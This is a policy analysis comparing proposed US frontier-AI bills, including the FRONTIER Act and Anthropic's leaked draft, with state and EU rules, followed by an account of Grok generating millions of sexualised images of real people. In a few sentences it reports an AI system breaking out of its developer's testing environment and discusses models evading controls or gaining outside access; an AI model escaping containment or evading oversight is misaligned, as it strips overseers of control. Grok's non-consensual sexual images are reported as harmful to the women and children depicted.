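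A frontier developer's tier then depends on both its revenue and its spending on AI development, counting its affiliates. A *large* frontier developer had more than $50 million in gross revenue over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the same period. A *very large* one had more than $5 billion in gross revenue and spent at least $10 billion over that period. The test applies again on the first day of every month.

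The lower revenue figure is easy to exceed, averaging less than $17 million a year, whereas California's test is $500 million in a single year. So whether most developers count as large will depend on their spending. Spending includes the cost of developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for it. The definition doesn't mention the cost of running models for customers, so that presumably doesn't count.

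An earlier draft by the same two sponsors, the Great American AI Act, set its threshold at revenue of more than $500 million, according to *AI Regulation in Development?*, a summary by the law firm Haug Partners. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defends the new test, arguing that tying coverage to research spending leaves start-ups alone.

Here are three invented developers, each of which has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

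| | Start-up | Mid-sized company | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, last 36 months | $20 million | $450 million | $60 billion |
| Revenue, last year | $15 million | $300 million | $35 billion |
| AI development spending, last 36 months | $4 billion | $1.2 billion | $50 billion |
| AI development spending, last year | $1.5 billion | $600 million | $25 billion |
| Tier under the FRONTIER Act | Lowest | Large | Very large |
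| Large under the three state laws | No | No | Yes |

The federal bill would impose the heavier duties on the mid-sized company, which has the same annual revenue as the developer that escaped them in the comparison of state laws. The start-up has spent more than three times as much on AI as the mid-sized company, but it stays in the lowest tier because it sells almost nothing. A laboratory with rich investors and no product could stay there for years. It's hard to see why the sponsors kept a revenue condition, since a company that can spend $4 billion can afford an auditor.

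### What each tier has to do

The federal bill would require every frontier developer to publish a short report on each new model, avoid knowingly false statements in it, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. New York and Illinois impose similar duties, but their laws let officials fine only large developers for hiding an incident. Under the federal bill, a frontier start-up that hid one would risk fines of up to $1 million a day.

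The bill also covers more incidents than California's law. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts even if nobody gets hurt, and so does loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. It reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment, but the bill doesn't define the phrase, so a developer might read it more narrowly.

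Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, undergo an annual compliance audit, and send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They would have to register and pay fees or face a penalty of $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

In California, a company can comply even if its framework requires almost nothing. The federal bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. This is probably the most important difference for the mid-sized company. As in Illinois, the auditor checks only whether the company follows its framework, so the value of the audit depends on how much the framework requires.

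A company in the very large tier would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

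This is a risk threshold of the kind Koessler and her co-authors discuss, but it has no number, and the permitted risk grows with the model's usefulness. If an IVO expects a model to speed up the discovery of new medicines, it could accept a higher chance of an epidemic than it would from a model that writes advertising. An IVO would have to estimate the chance of an AI-assisted attack, which is already hard, then estimate the benefits and find some way to compare the two.

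The IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO gives its opinion on whether the response is enough. The bill doesn't require the developer to follow the recommendations, although the Under Secretary's rules might. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

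An IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives it a good reason to report problems. But the developer chooses the IVO, and the bill makes IVOs immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The duty to retain an IVO also can't begin until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on a client. Until then, even a giant developer would have only a compliance audit.

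### Thresholds that can only go up

The Under Secretary could raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, and would have to review them at least every two years and give 180 days' notice of any change.

The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider, among other things, better algorithms, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold. However, if a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today takes 10^25 in 2029, the Under Secretary could publish that finding but would need a new law to act on it.

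Kumar and Manning expect the number of models above 10^26 FLOP to keep growing, which is a reason to want the power to raise the threshold. But the tiers already protect small developers from the expensive duties, and the lowest tier only has to publish a web page and report accidents. So the bill allows increases in the threshold, which are the changes least needed.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also starts at 10^26 but would require developers to submit their models for government testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition under that bill, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it. This process is slower, but it could broaden or narrow the definition.

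### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power covers all three tiers, so it applies to the start-up too.

The Secretary can issue a provisional order after making a preliminary determination, but must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 more to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, which leaves 5 days to replace the provisional order with a final one. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.

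The developer can't ask a court to review a provisional order until a final order exists, except to argue that the law is unconstitutional. A federal court in Washington can overturn the final order only on limited grounds, for example if it is arbitrary. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

"Imminent" may be a weaker condition than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this covers a model that creates the risk now, even if an attack would take two years to prepare. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, but the Secretary would have a respectable argument for acting early.

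The definition of catastrophic risk comes mostly from California's, but it covers help with cyber weapons as well as biological or nuclear ones, as long as the help isn't publicly available. It could therefore include the gang's supervised attack on hospitals, which California's definition seems to miss.

An order would also apply to fine-tuned or compressed copies of the model, and to any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. This deals with distillation better than counting the parent model's compute, because it requires no calculation. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act with them, so a foreign company that had already collected the outputs could still use them. The power also doesn't cover models trained with less than 10^26 operations, so the Secretary couldn't use it against a model like DeepSeek-R1.

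### Which state laws would survive

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, including consumer protection and criminal law, and their rules for people and companies that deploy or use AI. They could also still pass laws to protect minors, for example from sexual content or material that promotes self-harm.

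So California could still prosecute someone who uses a chatbot to defraud pensioners, and could make new rules for companies that use AI to screen tenants, but it could not require a safety framework from OpenAI.

In their summary, the sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as the override's target. The word "new" makes this less certain than they may have intended, because all three laws would predate the federal one. If the override does displace them, it seems to do so the day the bill becomes law, while the federal duty to have a framework starts a year later. A large developer might therefore have no enforceable duty to follow a framework during that year.

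The boundary also puts some ordinary harms on the federal side. The clause on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whatever their size and whoever developed the model. Suppose a state wanted to make developers report when their chatbots contributed to an adult's suicide. The exception for minors wouldn't apply, and the exception for rules on deployment doesn't allow substantive duties on developers for how they evaluate or release models. A developer could plausibly argue that the state can't require these reports, even though the federal law wouldn't require them either.

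The override also appears to leave states free to ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. A state could also keep its whistleblower protections, because the bill has no rules of its own on that subject.

Many people who opposed state AI laws mainly wanted a federal law to override them. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the Trump White House, drafted a model statute that paired transparency duties with a three-year national "learning period" to prevent what he called a patchwork of precautionary rules (Ball, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*). After the Illinois House passed its audit requirement in May, Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued that safety campaigners would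 no longer give up state laws in exchange for a federal law without audits. The FRONTIER Act, introduced two months later, includes audits.

### The case for regulating the company

Ball has also argued for sorting developers by size. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, his 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper with Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes applying frontier rules to the large companies that develop the most powerful models, instead of to particular models or uses. A company might qualify, for example, by spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

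One argument for this is that many of the dangers come from how a company behaves. Whether a thief can steal a model's weights depends on the company's security, and whether staff notice a model evading its controls depends on their monitoring. The risk can also arise before there is a product to regulate. When the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, Representative Erin Houchin pointed out that a leading AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

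Spending is also a more stable threshold than training compute when methods change. A company that distils its best model into a smaller one, or makes a model reason for longer instead of training it for longer, changes the relation between training compute and capability, but its budget stays much the same. Financial regulators have long focused on the company too, supervising a bank as a whole because they can't usefully license each loan.

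The main weakness of Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold is that it could miss a small developer with a dangerous model. A laboratory could pay for the training compute of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and the genome model Evo 2 and still spend less than one per cent of that amount. If one of those models could help a novice make a pathogen, it would be dangerous however small the company that trained it.

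The usual reply is that new dangers appear first at the largest companies, as the AI Security Institute's results suggest for cyberattacks, so testing at those companies would give everyone else early warning. That warning helps only if somebody repairs software or makes new rules in the months before smaller developers catch up.

The FRONTIER Act uses company size only to sort developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. A small developer above 10^26 FLOP therefore has at least some duties, which it wouldn't under a pure entity test. But a company that spends $20 billion on specialised models, each trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, has no duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would cover that company, but neither approach covers a small laboratory with a small model.

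### Anthropic's draft

A second federal proposal, the AEGIS Act, has leaked. Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been showing the draft bill to members of Congress. Its ideas come from a policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. To be covered by the framework, a developer must train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and also pass one of two size tests: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or annual spending on AI research and development above $1 billion.

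Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that the version of the leaked draft last edited on 29 September has a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a revenue test of $500 million. The compute threshold is equal to the EU's and a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's.

The June framework covers two of the three invented developers, the giant and the start-up. The start-up is covered because it spent $1.5 billion last year, and a developer can qualify on either revenue or spending. The mid-sized company, which the FRONTIER Act puts in its large tier, meets neither threshold. It has no duties under the framework, which has no lower tier.

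The government's power to stop a model also differs. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, reports that the government could stop a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, which a federal judge in Washington would have to order.

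| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 |
| Role of company size | Decides how many duties a developer has | Decides whether a developer has any |
| Who can halt a model | Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Length of the first halt | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
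| Outside evaluators | Licensed for the very large tier | Registered with the Commerce Department |
| Payment of evaluators | Rules on funding and conflicts of interest to follow | By the developer, but not tied to the result |

The reported list of causes leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act includes. A judge might therefore have no power to halt a model that was about to help someone make a nerve agent. The American magazine Mother Jones objected that this power also doesn't cover fraud and smaller disasters.

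The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export restrictions led Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. This experience gives Anthropic an obvious interest in making officials persuade a judge before they issue such sudden orders, though others might reasonably want the same protection.

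### Would it sweep in start-ups?

David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had welcomed the shorter review period in Trump's order, attacked the draft from the industry's side. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes part of his post, in which he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

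He is right about the compute threshold. If costs keep falling at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, renting the chips for a 10^25 FLOP training run would cost about $1.3 million by 2029. The threshold would then exclude hardly any serious AI company.

But a start-up would also have to meet the entity test to have any duties under the June framework. One with $30 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget would have none, however many models it trains. The framework adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation, so rising prices alone wouldn't bring that start-up under it. Sacks's warning makes more sense for established software firms. A firm that earns $500 million from products with AI features and trains one model of its own above 10^25 would have the same duties as OpenAI.

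### Would it make a dangerous model harder to stop?

Safety advocates disliked the draft for nearly the opposite reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, collected their reactions. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote that parts of the draft made him "viscerally angry" and that passing it would leave people less protected against catastrophe than they are now.

Calvin has two main objections, which he thinks are much worse in combination. The first is that the draft seems to stop states and their courts from suspending a model to protect their residents from imminent catastrophe. The second is that only the federal government could then act, and it would have to meet too high a standard. The Commerce Department would have to show in detail that no alternative would prevent the disaster, and the court would not defer to the department's judgement. The court would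 also have to consider how stopping the model would harm the developer, while the draft lists no reasons for stopping it that the court must consider.

States are trying to use the power Calvin wants to protect. Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. The states may well lose, but if Calvin is right about the draft, the draft could prevent such a request from succeeding even where the danger was plain. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause restricts only federal officials, and its override of state law doesn't mention suspending models.

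Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad", but he is unlikely to object to the idea of an entity test, since he had recommended one a year earlier.

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly, criticized Anthropic by citing its June framework, which says Congress should override state law only if the federal regime meets or exceeds the framework's strongest measures. Bores argues that the draft is weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, for example on how quickly developers must report incidents. The framework gives them 15 days, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

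Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), who led the paper on defining "frontier model", was more generous. He thought the bill "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with going further than other developers. He had criticized the Great American AI Act too, concluding in a LawAI commentary that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would override state law.

Bullock finds Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly on the power to make rules and the power to shut a model down. He accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit both powers, because presidents could abuse them against companies they dislike. He prefers Anthropic's version on some points, such as employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information. But he thinks not licensing the auditors is a serious mistake, because they would then compete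 to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

Views on shutdown powers depend on which of two errors people fear more. An official who can act before seeing a judge may stop a safe model or punish a company for its politics. The company then loses a few weeks of sales, and perhaps more if customers stop trusting it. If an official has to prove the danger first, a model may do irreversible harm while lawyers prepare the case. When a risk really is imminent, acting too late is much worse. The FRONTIER Act's short halt followed by a hearing therefore seems better, although its ban on early court review gives a hostile official more freedom than necessary.

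### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the criticism in a post that thezvi reprints. He described the draft as a translation of the June framework for a few congressional offices, and said it didn't include everything Anthropic wants in law.

Cimino said the override of state law should be narrow and promised to rewrite that part to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. Stanciuc (2026) also reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would revise the draft.

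He defended the use of a court but conceded that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also said the draft leaves export controls and other national security powers in place. That description seems to conflict with the reported clause that bars every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model. It matters a good deal which description is right, because June's halt relied on export controls.

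Cimino said the harm threshold came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He pointed to two changes Anthropic had made since the summer's incidents. The first would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release. The second would require developers to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, which would close a gap in California's reporting rules.

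Mowshowitz welcomed the change on internal use but wasn't satisfied with the rest. He argues that comparing a halt with ordinary workplace safety orders, as Cimino did, understates a danger that may be irreversible. He also thinks the company misjudged the timing, because it offered a weaker compromise than one that already existed.

### Where the bills stand

Congress had passed neither proposal by December 2026. It was out of session when the leak happened and did not return until after the November elections. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a 5 November note by the law firm Baker Botts, describes Anthropic's text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

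In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, drafted a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. They were close to proposing it when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl News report relayed by Newsquawk, a financial news service.

The senators are discussing a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. This would go further than requiring developers to publish a framework, because a court could find that a developer had followed its own framework and still been careless. It would also bring frontier AI law closer to ordinary negligence law. Legislators would still need a scope threshold to decide which developers it covers, but they wouldn't need to specify in advance which capabilities call for which safeguards.

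Bills that Congress hasn't passed by the start of January lapse and need to be reintroduced. Democratic majorities take office that month, and Democrats have generally resisted overriding state AI laws, so a new bill will probably need a narrower override or more federal duties. Trahan's support for the FRONTIER Act shows that some Democrats will accept an override if they get enough in return. President Trump would still have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of both houses voted to overturn his veto, and he has dismissed people calling for AI to slow down as "negative forces".

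## Sexual images made with Grok: individual victims in large numbers

For about two weeks at the start of 2026, users of the social network X had Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, alter photographs of real women and children to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Neither the federal bills nor the state laws would have covered this, because they define catastrophe by deaths, injuries and damage to property.

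### How many images

Grok has a public account on X, which xAI owns. Users could send the account a photograph with a short instruction, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. These requests became common in late December 2025. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

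Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models to estimate how many were sexual. One model picked out pictures of women and the other judged whether a picture was sexual. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexual, which comes to at least 1.8 million when extrapolated to the full set.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, instead drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over about 11 days. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which suggests a total of about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The centre counted men and children as well as women and included people in underwear or swimwear, which probably explains some of the gap between the two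 estimates.

The centre's figure for children is less certain because it rests on 101 images in the sample. These scale up to about 23,000, but sampling error alone could put the total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats 23,000 as a minimum and calls all of these images child sexual abuse material. The count doesn't support that label, since a picture of a child in swimwear could meet the centre's definition but not the legal one.

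Neither estimate shows how many images were illegal. The centre didn't assess whether the people in the images had consented, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, and a picture like Musk's would have counted as sexualised. But if only one in a hundred of the 3 million was illegal, that would be 30,000 illegal images in 11 days. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

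On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of pictures. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* attributes the change to pressure from European regulators. On 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, X also stopped Grok's account from making pictures of real people in revealing clothing. After that, Grok mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis but still made pictures of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

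These restrictions didn't extend to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Reuters testers found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when told that those people had not consented. By October the company, now called SpaceXAI, had stopped British users of the app from generating pornographic content (*UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026)).

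### Above the compute threshold, outside the definitions

If Grok 3 was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as reported, xAI had crossed both the European and the American thresholds long before the scandal. xAI doesn't appear to have published how much compute went into the model that generated the images, which may be separate from the model that processes the request and much smaller.

This hardly matters in California, where SB 53 treats any company that has trained a frontier model as a frontier developer. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, in the middle of the surge. With X's revenue included, xAI was almost certainly a large frontier developer too.

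Even so, SB 53 did not require xAI to do anything about the pictures. Three million humiliating pictures don't meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. xAI apparently had no critical safety incident to report either, since Grok did what its users asked and nobody had stolen the model's weights or lost control of it.

xAI had signed the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. Three of the chapter's four specified risks (weapons, cyber offence and loss of control) plainly don't cover sexual images. The fourth, harmful manipulation, is about distorting what people believe. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that the victims included Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, whom Grok showed in a bikini at users' request. A fake picture of a politician could mislead voters, but this kind of picture violates her dignity even if every viewer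 knows it is fake.

The AI Office couldn't have acted in January anyway, because its enforcement powers only began in August.

### Could harm to rights on this scale be systemic?

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is broader than the Code's four risks and includes harm to fundamental rights, so it can reasonably be read to cover the Grok images. Sexual fakes violate the right to privacy, and sexual fakes of children also violate children's right to protection. Millions of images in 11 days seems a large enough scale to qualify as systemic.

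But a systemic risk also has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and people have used AI to make fake sexual images since about 2017. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) warns that the definition's focus on frontier capabilities may also exclude other harms, even large-scale discrimination.

Even if older tools were much clumsier than Grok, that probably would not support the broad reading under the Act's wording, although the EU's Court of Justice could read "specific" more loosely. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said the older tools never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform". The distribution and integration came from X, while an advanced model that understands plain instructions may have contributed to the ease of use. With a much smaller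 model behind the same account, there would probably have been about as many victims.

Hacker and colleagues think the definition itself is too narrow. They would judge a risk by four criteria:

- the scale of the expected damage
- whether there is collective harm beyond the sum of the individual harms
- whether the harm is irreversible
- whether complex connections let it spread

The Grok images fit the scale criterion for systemic risk well, and they are hard to remove once strangers have copied them. Collective harm is plausible, for example if women stop posting photographs or withdraw from public debate, but neither image count measures that.

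Hacker and colleagues also treat the combination of an AI system with a large platform as a source of systemic risk in its own right, because it can create a self-reinforcing loop. This fits X well. Each picture Grok posted also advertised the feature by showing other users what they could ask for. Hacker and colleagues wrote their draft three months before the surge, so they didn't design the category around it.

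### The Digital Services Act and the investigation of X

Hacker and colleagues think that the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The DSA's strictest duties begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU. X had 112 million when the Commission designated it in April 2023, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). The threshold depends on how many people a service reaches, so a platform can't avoid it by using a smaller model.

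"Systemic risk" also means something different in the DSA. The Act lists four kinds: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate and elections; and harm to minors or people's well-being, which includes gender-based violence. The risk has to come from the service, but it needn't be new or depend on advanced technology. A feature that predictably produces thousands of faked sexual images is a systemic risk, even though each image has an individual victim and a single one would be a matter for the police and X's complaints team.

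A very large platform must assess these risks every year, and before it adds a feature that could greatly change them. On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had done this for Grok and taken adequate precautions. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the risks "seem to have materialised". An official told reporters that X's changes so far had not convinced the Commission. The Commission also extended a 2023 investigation to cover X's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see, because X had recently based it on Grok.

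Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed all three variants of Grok because each is either part of X or a related system. If she is wrong, a platform could leave its most dangerous feature out of the assessment by offering it as a separate service. Grok's own app might then escape the strictest duties, which apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for Grok in late 2025, and the number in the EU alone could well be below that threshold.

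The investigation was still undecided when she wrote on 3 December 2026. The Commission had fined X €120 million a year earlier, but that fine was for misleading verification badges, poor advertising transparency and restricting researchers' access to data. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* reports that the only other company fined under the DSA so far is the shopping site Temu. A platform that breaks the DSA can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

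Ten months without a decision is a long time when most of the pictures appeared in less than two weeks. Regulators did influence X sooner, since it tightened its restrictions before the investigation formally opened. But the DSA's main advantage was supposed to come before launch, when a proper risk assessment would have required X to consider what users would do with a public image editor.

### Britain and the United States

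Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened its own investigation in January under the Online Safety Act. It has looked at how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X dealt with their reports. By its October update, Ofcom had gathered the evidence but had not reached even a provisional finding. It also discovered that some accounts without age checks could still see pornography on X, a problem X has since fixed.

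Authorities in India and Malaysia also investigated. Le Monde, cited by Vergnolle, reported that French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value.

The main US federal law on such images is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Platforms that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. The Act has no compute threshold and no minimum number of users.

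The Act would have helped only some of the people depicted in Grok's images. The duty to remove images began in May 2026, four months after the surge. The Act covers nudity and sexual conduct, so most of the bikini pictures would fall outside it. It also applies only to publishing an image, so it doesn't cover someone who makes one in Grok's app and keeps it. Where Grok's own account posted the picture, prosecutors would have to decide whether the user who typed the request or the company that ran the account had "knowingly" published it.

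Removal also starts with the victim, who has to find the picture, prove who she is and send a request. If fifty strangers have each made a different picture of her, she has to identify every one.

### The EU's ban on undressing tools

The EU has since targeted the tools used to make such images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July, and its ban on "nudification" took effect on 2 December. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, thought the Commission lacked the means, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem. Instead of reprimanding platforms, he said, "we should tackle the technology behind it and ban it" (Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)).

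Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reproduces the wording. The ban covers AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material, for which consent is no excuse. It applies to:

- providers of a system whose intended purpose is to make such material
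- providers of a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes it without significant technical modification, and that lacks reasonable safeguards
- deployers, i.e. those who use a system, if they use it for this purpose

The rule on safeguards matters most for a product like Grok. xAI didn't sell Grok as an undressing tool, but the surge showed that sexual images were a foreseeable result. A provider has to account for likely misuse and correct misuse that people report. The rule resembles negligence law in that an occasional safeguard failure needn't make the product illegal, but leaving a known fault uncorrected probably would.

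The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. An undressing website with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €70,000, which its owner might treat as a cost of doing business.

The ban may also miss many of the pictures that led to it. It doesn't cover edits that leave the exposure of intimate parts and the nature of any sexual activity unchanged. Replacing a woman's dress with a bikini may not expose any intimate parts, so the picture of Busch might still be allowed. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) reports a related concern from the researcher Silvia Semenzin that cultures define intimacy differently. The Commission could clarify this in its guidelines, and the draft is open for comment until 8 January 2027.

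### What the ban can reach

A compute threshold would be almost useless against these tools. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download from 2022, reported using about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. Even at the chips' full rated speed, that is only

1.5 × 10^5 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP

or about a sixtieth of the EU's threshold. Lowering the threshold to include such a model would sweep in a great many harmless ones. The ban applies whatever the model's size, so nobody has to revise it as algorithms improve.

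It also applies before anyone publishes a picture, and to services far too small for the DSA's strictest duties. A regulator can test whether a tool has working safeguards, much as Reuters tested Grok, without waiting for a victim to complain. That partly answers Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate who thinks requiring victims to be identifiable sets too high a bar for them. Semenzin would go further and make whoever created or shared an image prove they had consent.

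However, legislators can ban only the harms they already know about. This ban took effect eleven months after the surge, and it doesn't cover the next unwelcome use of AI. With a compute threshold, regulators can at least identify which new models to examine for dangers that nobody has listed.

Enforcement has started slowly. UA.News reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the regulators they needed, and eleven other countries had only temporary ones. Websites based outside the EU will be particularly hard to fine.

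On the first day of the ban, the Commission therefore also used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). This seems more promising than pursuing each developer, because an app that disappears from app stores and search results loses most of its customers even if nobody can find its owner.

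Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or should have enforced the rules it already had. For pictures on X, she has a good case for enforcement, since the DSA already covered the platform. The DSA did much less about small websites and private use. The table compares four ways to make the same fake nude image of an adult.

| Where someone makes the picture | AI Act's systemic-risk duties | DSA's duties for very large platforms | TAKE IT DOWN Act | EU ban |
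|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's public account on X | Probably don't cover this harm | Apply | Applies to publication | Applies if safeguards are inadequate |
| Grok's own app, in private | Probably don't cover this harm | Disputed | Applies only if someone publishes it | Applies if safeguards are inadequate |
| A small undressing website | Don't apply | Don't apply | Applies only if someone publishes it | Applies |
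| A downloaded model on a home computer | Don't apply if the model is small | Don't apply | Applies only if someone publishes it | May apply to the provider |

Undressing tools that run on home computers are the hardest to control. The AI Act exempts much open-source software from its rules but not from its bans, so a developer who gives such a tool away is still covered by the ban. But the ban doesn't remove the copies people already have. If a general image model needs significant modification before it will generate these images, its original developer isn't responsible, and whoever published the modification may be anonymous.

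The user probably isn't covered either, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who fakes pictures of a classmate on his own laptop is therefore a matter for national criminal law. A separate EU directive requires member states to make it a crime by June 2027 to publish such fakes where this is likely to cause serious harm. Until the teenager shares a picture, no company has a server log or user report that could reveal it.

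## Harms that neither set of rules fully covers

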